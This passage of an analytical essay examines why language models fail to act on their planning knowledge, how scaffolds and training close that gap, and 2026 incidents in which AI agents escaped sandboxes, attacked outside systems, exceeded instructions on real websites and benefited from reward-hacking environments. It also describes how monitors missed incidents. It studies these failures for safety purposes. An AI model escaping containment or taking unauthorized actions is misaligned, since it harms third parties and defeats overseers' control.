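The skill score compares a model's total cost with two reference points. A simple reordering rule that ignores the symptoms scores 0, and a planning program given the same dashboard as the model scores 1. In one run, the rule cost $9,101, the program averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Compared with the rule, Claude saved $562 and the program saved $2,169, so Claude scored 0.26.

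| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill score | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models usually identified a problem in the week it began. The two with the worst scores did so slightly sooner than the other two, so how quickly they identified problems doesn't explain the difference in scores.

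In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but stopped ordering by sea because it already had 104 units in transit. Those units were stuck behind the same port, and the company was out of stock for the last four weeks of the run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more when customers were buying about 20 a week. The costs of that response continued long after the canal reopened.

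It's debatable whether these cases show a failure to act on knowledge. Gemma2 had calculated the right button, but Claude Sonnet 5 hadn't worked out what to order. It knew that the port was blocked, but its stated reason for ordering nothing was wrong. The models seem to have lacked the calculation that leads from a diagnosis to an order. The planning program also had an advantage because it used the exact probabilities with which problems start and end, while the models had only a description in words. Deb and Krishnan ran each model once per scenario and covered a single line of business.

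Still, the results make it hard to argue that the gap disappeared with the small models of 2024. They also show that a bad planner can do a lot of damage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left fewer shelves empty than Claude Sonnet 5 in the weeks it diagnosed correctly, but it cost the company more because it did too much.

### What a scaffold adds

The most direct way to turn answers into actions is to write a scaffold, a program that sends the model a goal and a description of the current situation and prompts it for the next action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model again, until the task is finished or a limit is reached. In the gathering problem, each message could include the number of gathering steps completed and the number of steps remaining. If the model can work out the best action from scratch on each call, it doesn't need to carry a plan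 between calls.

In longer tasks, however, what the scaffold lets the model remember can matter more than the loop. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses, around the same model. ARC Prize is the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people.

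With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it grew long. The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
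|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the difference between the harnesses is about as large when the settings match, and larger at lower effort. On the games that the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast with the better one.

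Both harnesses contain a loop, so this comparison shows how much of a model's ability a poor loop can hide, not what adding a loop to a bare model achieves. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the probable reason, based on tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with GPT-6 Astra suggest the same thing.

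Comparisons between models can confuse the effect of the model with the effect of the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the newer model accounts for the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the change of harness accounts for the rest.

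People outside the company that trained a model can also write a scaffold for it. Strands Agents, which publishes open-source software for building agents, reports that its scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands is reporting on its own product, so the result needs an independent check. If it holds up, a team without access to a leading model's weights brought out most of the model's ability at these games.

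Results on ARC-AGI-3 may overstate how much scaffolds help. Its games are deterministic and each has a definite goal, so a rule the model has learned and stored stays true. In the warehouse, a note that the port is blocked can be out of date a week later.

### Training a model to search in writing

Reinforcement learning can close part of the gap inside the model. The model attempts many tasks, writing out its reasoning before each action, and a developer scores the results. Training then makes the reasoning and actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If comparing several options before choosing leads to higher scores, the model will tend to do it more, even though nobody has written a search routine or told it to search.

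Written reasoning helped a lot in the bandit experiments. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model to answer without it, the model barely matched an untrained copy that was allowed to reason. With the space for reasoning doubled from 256 to 512 tokens, the smallest model performed as well as a trained model more than four times its size. Most of the computation goes into generating text. At 500 tokens a decision, one game of 50 presses takes 25,000 tokens, and training needs a very large number of games.

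Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied what happens during such reasoning. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze where the player has to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. They compared the move the model named when forced to answer immediately, without reasoning, with the move it made after reasoning.

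They measured the gap by estimating from the model's activations where it represented itself as being, inferring from its past choices how much it valued each position, and calculating how much value it gave up by not making the best move. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, a reduction of about 43%. These figures are rough because the inferred values correctly predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, with four moves to choose from.

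The researchers got better evidence by interrupting the model at many points in its reasoning and checking which move it would make. The probability of its eventual move rose from 0.35 at the start to 0.92 near the end, and its preferred move changed about six times before it settled. When they gave it a stretch of reasoning from another decision, it tended to make the move that suited that reasoning. Editing its activations had much less effect. The written text therefore seems to help determine the move, as one would expect if the model were using the text to search. But six changes of preference among four moves don't prove that it was comparing their results.

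When the reasoning text explicitly stated a decision, the model's preference had almost always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier. A monitor that reads the reasoning could still stop the action, but it would detect the decision late.

Training can also raise a model's average result without making it follow the method it was taught. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights on bandit problems until they did about as well as UCB, even in games six times as long as those used in training. Some were rewarded for copying UCB's choices and ended up outperforming it. Part of the gain came from greedier play. The trained models were more likely than the originals to abandon a good button permanently after a few bad results. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the gap had closed.

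Not every form of reinforcement learning helps, either. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that answer questions about scientific papers. Such a model may recognize that the answer is in another section and then repeat the same failed search. The models performed worse after a common reinforcement learning method than after supervised training alone. A method that made the models draft a plan first, and rewarded the draft separately, improved a score combining accuracy and efficiency by 5.5% for the smaller model and 3.2% for the larger one. These gains are modest for a method designed specifically to narrow the gap between planning knowledge and planning.

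A model can learn to act well without any written search. Schmied and colleagues trained one copy of a model on UCB's calculations and choices, and another on only UCB's choices. Both copies lost about as little reward as UCB itself. The copy trained only on choices resembles the device with the stored table.

### Using the model as a simulator

A developer can also have an ordinary program do the search and use the model only for predictions. In the gathering problem, the program would prompt the model with questions such as "If two gathering steps are complete and the agent gathers, what happens?" The model would predict that the agent becomes fully equipped and earns nothing. With four states and two actions, eight predictions are enough. The program then uses them to fill in the table by backward induction and find the best plan.

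The model never chooses an action here, so its greediness and its trouble following its own calculations don't matter. It only has to supply knowledge of what leads to what, which a pure predictor such as the Scientist AI could also do.

Larger problems make this take a lot of computation. With five possible actions at each step and no repeated situations, looking four steps ahead takes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 predictions. Longer sequences are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each prediction is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten predictions in a sequence will be right only about 60% of the time. The search will also favour plans that the model scores too highly, as in the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 plans.

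The planning program in *STOCKTAKE* suggests how much the approach could gain. Each week, it samples about 200 possible futures, works out what each of a short list of orders would cost in every future, and places the cheapest. It scores 1 by definition, compared with 0.62 for the best language model. But the program samples from the true rules of the simulated world, which a language model in that role would have to guess. The language model would also have to produce about 5,200 futures over 26 weeks, whereas the tested models wrote 26 explanations and the accompanying orders. Deb and Krishnan didn't test this combination, so the gain hasn't been measured.

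It often takes less work to have the model write the simulator as code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes models that can write a correct algorithm but lose track of the values when they carry it out themselves. Its remedy is to pass the algorithm to an interpreter, the program that runs code. For the gathering problem, the model would write the dozen-line solver once and read the printed table.

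GPT-6 Astra has done something like this for games whose rules it had to discover. ARC Prize also ran it in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets a model run its own code in an isolated environment. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote a program to find paths, another that included the rules of combat, a third that predicted the patrols' movements and a fourth that compared its predictions with what happened. Together these programs make up a search, a model of the world and a way of correcting that model.

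The testers supplied the loop and a place to run code, and the model supplied the planner. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, so they don't isolate how much the search programs added. But they show that a current model can turn what it knows about planning into working planning software for an unfamiliar problem. The model trained on text from before 1931 could manage only single-line programs and small edits.

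### The length of tasks that models complete

These experiments cover short games and one simulated business. For a broader trend, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task. This time horizon measures a model's ability, unlike the horizon of a planning problem, which is a setting.

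In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with a sixtyfold increase. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. However, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest values can't establish a precise trend.

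The rise isn't direct evidence that the knowing-doing gap has shrunk, because newer models also have more knowledge. But a task that takes a person several hours usually involves many decisions, each building on earlier ones. A model that failed to act on its own conclusions as often as Gemma2 did would rarely finish such a task.

### Whom the gap stops

The gap matters most for long plans that allow no mistakes. Suppose a plan needs ten correct actions in a row, and a model has a 24% chance of taking each action it has worked out, which is about Gemma2's rate. If each step is independent, the model completes the plan less than once in a million attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A fairly small improvement in follow-through can therefore make a long plan practical. A scaffold that reports each mistake and lets the model try again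 helps even more, because the model then has to repeat only a step instead of the whole plan.

This gives some protection against accidents. A weak model in a crude scaffold will probably not carry out an elaborate plan that nobody asked for, even if it could describe one. The protection depends on the model staying weak and the scaffold crude, and the developer will try to improve both.

The gap protects much less against users who can program, because they can write a loop in an afternoon or download one. The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the right loop can make a model better and cheaper. A company that offers a model only through its own servers keeps some control, since it can refuse to preserve hidden reasoning between requests, refuse to run code, or close the user's account. But users can keep notes and run code elsewhere, as the open-source scaffold for Claude Opus 5 seems to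 show.

Someone with a copy of the weights can do all this and also train the model. Schmied and colleagues trained their small models on a single server with eight high-end chips. A leading model would need far more hardware and many more tokens, so most thieves couldn't do the reinforcement learning, but a government or a large company could. Those who can't afford it can still use the scaffold and the external search program.

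The gap gives no protection against the developer. An agent that recognizes a blocked port but then orders the wrong amount is a bad product, and the company that sells it will use every available method to fix it. The overhang argument implies that a gap that stays open for years and then closes suddenly could be worse than one that closes gradually.

Users who want only advice don't need software to get around the gap between planning knowledge and planning, because they carry out the actions themselves. Gemma2 named the right button 87% of the time, so a person who followed its calculations and ignored its choices would have played far better than the model did.

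## Whether limits on tools, horizons and access hold in practice

If a few lines of code can turn a knowledgeable model into a planner, safety depends heavily on what the planner can access and how long it can keep working. In 2026 several AI companies found out how well they controlled both in their strongest models, which already contained planning theory and worked in loops.

During tests, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached computer systems outside the companies' control, in some cases because somebody had left internet access open by mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work until they had better controls.

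### What the companies stopped

| Company and start | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Resumed case by case, with many workloads still paused on August 18 |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |
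| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its summer measures to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the company's "Critical" level. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

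Anthropic explained the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused the training environments, outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cybersecurity tests. Meanwhile, it built a program that detects when a model tries to leave its test environment and blocks the action before it runs. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

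Accounts of what caused OpenAI's September training pause differ. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it came hours after the company disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, linked it to a research model that gained limited internet access through a configuration error. By OpenAI's later count, the pause began 11 days before October 1, on September 20. That was five days before the disclosure, so the second account fits better.

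OpenAI set a condition for resuming instead of a date. It would wait until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

### What has happened since October

OpenAI resumed training on October 1. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, it described moving the work to offline environments. It had also set its own agents to look for ways out of these environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which led to the live internet, and the company fixed them. OpenAI added that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of routes that are harder to exploit.

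Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed that the company met its condition. On October 22, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic's latest delay postpones a more capable model, whereas the earlier pauses restricted what existing models could do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

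Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The delay to pretraining is partial because smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

### Limits that were missing and limits that gave way

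By definition, a planner can't affect a system it has no way to reach. The practical question is whether developers can cut off a planner's access, and keep it cut off, when the planner is capable enough to be dangerous without that limit.

The incidents at Anthropic and Meta provide little evidence on this question, because they came from failures to set up the limits correctly. Anthropic has now identified four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Internet access was open in those tests, although everyone intended it to be closed. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as planned. Meta likewise attributed its incident to a testing company's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

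OpenAI's July incident is more troubling because its models escaped a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, through a previously unknown flaw. This was arguably a failure of execution too, since engineers can fix any particular flaw, but the practical principle fails if stronger planners find new flaws as fast as engineers fix the old ones.

OpenAI's search for escape routes could help to settle this if the company published how much effort each discovery took. If its agents took 100 hours to find the first route, 1,000 to find the next and 10,000 to find the one after that, escape would be getting harder. If each route took 100 hours, the fixes would have achieved little, however many the company made.

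In other cases the access was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorized actions. In one incident Condon describes, OpenAI agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. The only limit here was an instruction, so no technical barrier failed. These cases are evidence against the idea that a designer can give a planner broad access and control its methods by specifying them in instructions.

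Even so, poor instructions made some of the incidents more likely. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to target. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording can turn out to be false, and the model may then conclude that the systems it sees aren't real.

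The failures were also rare enough for ordinary testing to miss. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. These involved six runs, or one in every 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, a test of 500 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including an affected run. Companies run these evaluations many thousands of times, so a single layer of protection that almost always works will still fail occasionally. Anthropic says it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment.

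### How long an agent keeps going

The evidence on horizons is thinner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and used by a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed, and OpenAI paused access. The company's explanation is that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

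Longer tasks give an agent more chances to take an unwanted action. If each step has a one in 1,000 chance of being unwanted, and the steps are independent, a task of ten steps includes at least one unwanted action about 1% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps about 63% of the time. Persistence could raise the risk further, because an agent that has tried every permitted approach and failed has only unpermitted ones left to try.

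OpenAI responded by improving the model's training, giving users more control and adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions, rather than by keeping the model to short tasks. It then restored limited access. Monitoring whole sequences can catch small risks that add up, which a guardrail that judges each action separately may miss.

A simple time limit might have prevented some of the incidents. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Whether a two-hour limit would have helped depends on when each model first left the exercise, which a timestamped log would show. Such a limit would also have stopped the models from finishing many legitimate tasks.

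None of this tests BoMAI or MONA. Stopping an agent after two hours limits how long it runs, but training may still have taught it to choose actions for their long-term results.

### Two explanations of the incidents

In September, Yoshua Bengio traced the incidents to the way companies train their models. He explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then makes them more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. After training, a model behaves as if rewards were still coming. In his account, the model searches approximately for actions that achieve its goals, and a larger model with more training searches better.

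Bengio therefore expects this behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless companies change the principles of training. A better-sealed environment would give an agent fewer opportunities to behave this way but would not remove the cause.

Anthropic puts more weight on defects in particular training environments. Some environments reward a model for cheating, and others contain tasks that it can't complete honestly. In April, before the public disclosures, the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors, so flawed environments stayed in use.

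Anthropic trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulated tests, the model attacked systems outside its sandbox to get high scores. Before this training, the model behaved less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to harmful actions well beyond the original tasks, although another language model simulated the results of every action.

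The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because Bengio would also expect a model to keep doing what earned rewards. The explanations differ on whether sound environments are enough to keep a model within its instructions. To test this, researchers could train another copy for equally long on 80 environments without known defects. If that copy also exceeded its instructions, and more capable models did so more often, the results would support Bengio's explanation. The flawed environments would also be useful for testing MONA, which aims to prevent hacks that developers haven't noticed.

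Results from Anthropic's newer models partly support its approach. In a simulated copy of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still far too high to rely on the models' restraint. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do elsewhere.

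Anthropic also concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that they were on the real internet. But this tendency didn't increase during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause. These findings don't fit easily with a simple version of either explanation.

The two sides also partly explain different events. In its incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. Bengio was writing about the wider set of incidents that year, including some in which agents coordinated.

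### Records that would tell the failures apart

Configuration files and network logs can show whether a limit was in force when an agent crossed it. The exact prompt shows whether anyone had told the agent what the limit was. With those records, an investigator can distinguish a missing limit from one the agent got past.

Companies also have to look for incidents before they can explain them. Rep. Greg Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident known at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August, Anthropic found an earlier incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

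A model's written account of its own reasons is weaker evidence. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems they attacked were simulated. It later withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models had written.

It changed its mind partly because of experiments in which it restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, with some of the evidence altered. Claude Mythos 5 usually continued even when the signs that the systems were real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable, so confusion alone doesn't explain what it did. Claude Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was a real company, and it attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorized the attack. A clear statement of permitted targets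 might well have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but it would be unwise to expect that one would have prevented the Mythos 5 incident.

Outsiders also need access to these records. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic has promised to give it transcripts from outside the period in question and to let it interview employees.

### The commercial pull towards agents

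The way AI companies work gives some support to Gwern's argument that competition favours agents. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were using coding agents throughout the day and that their use was rising faster than other teams'. A pause on tool use therefore slows development of the next model as well as testing of the current one.

The safeguards also take computing power and staff, and they slow product work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind faster ones.

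The companies paused despite these costs, which is some evidence that competition doesn't make restraint impossible. But OpenAI's broadest pause lasted only 11 days, and none of the companies gave up agents. By moving training offline, OpenAI kept the loop and removed the internet connection. Such strict limits on access are easiest to maintain inside a laboratory, because customers often buy an agent so that it can use their email, files and accounts.

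### Work that doesn't need an acting system

An AI system can do some useful work without taking actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest using their predictor for forecasting, generating hypotheses and other scientific work. A doctor who wants to know the probability of a diagnosis, or an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge is safe, doesn't need the system to act on the answer.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

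Anthropic's new program checks an agent's actions before they run, and LawZero intends to do the same. The incidents suggest this could be valuable, partly because an agent can do a lot in the hour that responding to an alert may take. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity.

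A monitor that Anthropic tested on Claude Mythos 5's reasoning missed an incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A predictor built to LawZero's design would record only that the model had made the claim, then estimate how likely the claim was to be true. This is the right approach in principle, but nobody has yet shown that a trained predictor would follow it reliably.

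Guardrails make agents safer without replacing them, which is useful because some work depends on acting and observing the result. Anthropic reported in October that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. The model proposed a design, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of the designs were at least ten times better than published ones. Having a person submit each design to the evaluator would have slowed the work without obviously making it safer.

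That loop needs access only to an evaluator. The same model was involved in the incident that most concerned Anthropic, so its usefulness in one loop and the harm it did in another depended partly on what each loop could access. For research of this kind, a loop restricted to an evaluator may keep most of the benefit, but it is much less suitable for an agent that has to negotiate with suppliers or repair a customer's website.

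Researchers could measure what people lose without a system that can act by assigning the same tasks to three groups. One would get a model that only gives advice, another the same model as an agent in a sealed environment, and the third the same agent with ordinary access. The researchers would compare the quality of the finished work, the hours people spent on it and the number of actions outside the instructions. The results would depend heavily on the tasks, since advice might be almost as good as an agent for choosing a drug to test but nearly useless for keeping a server running overnight.
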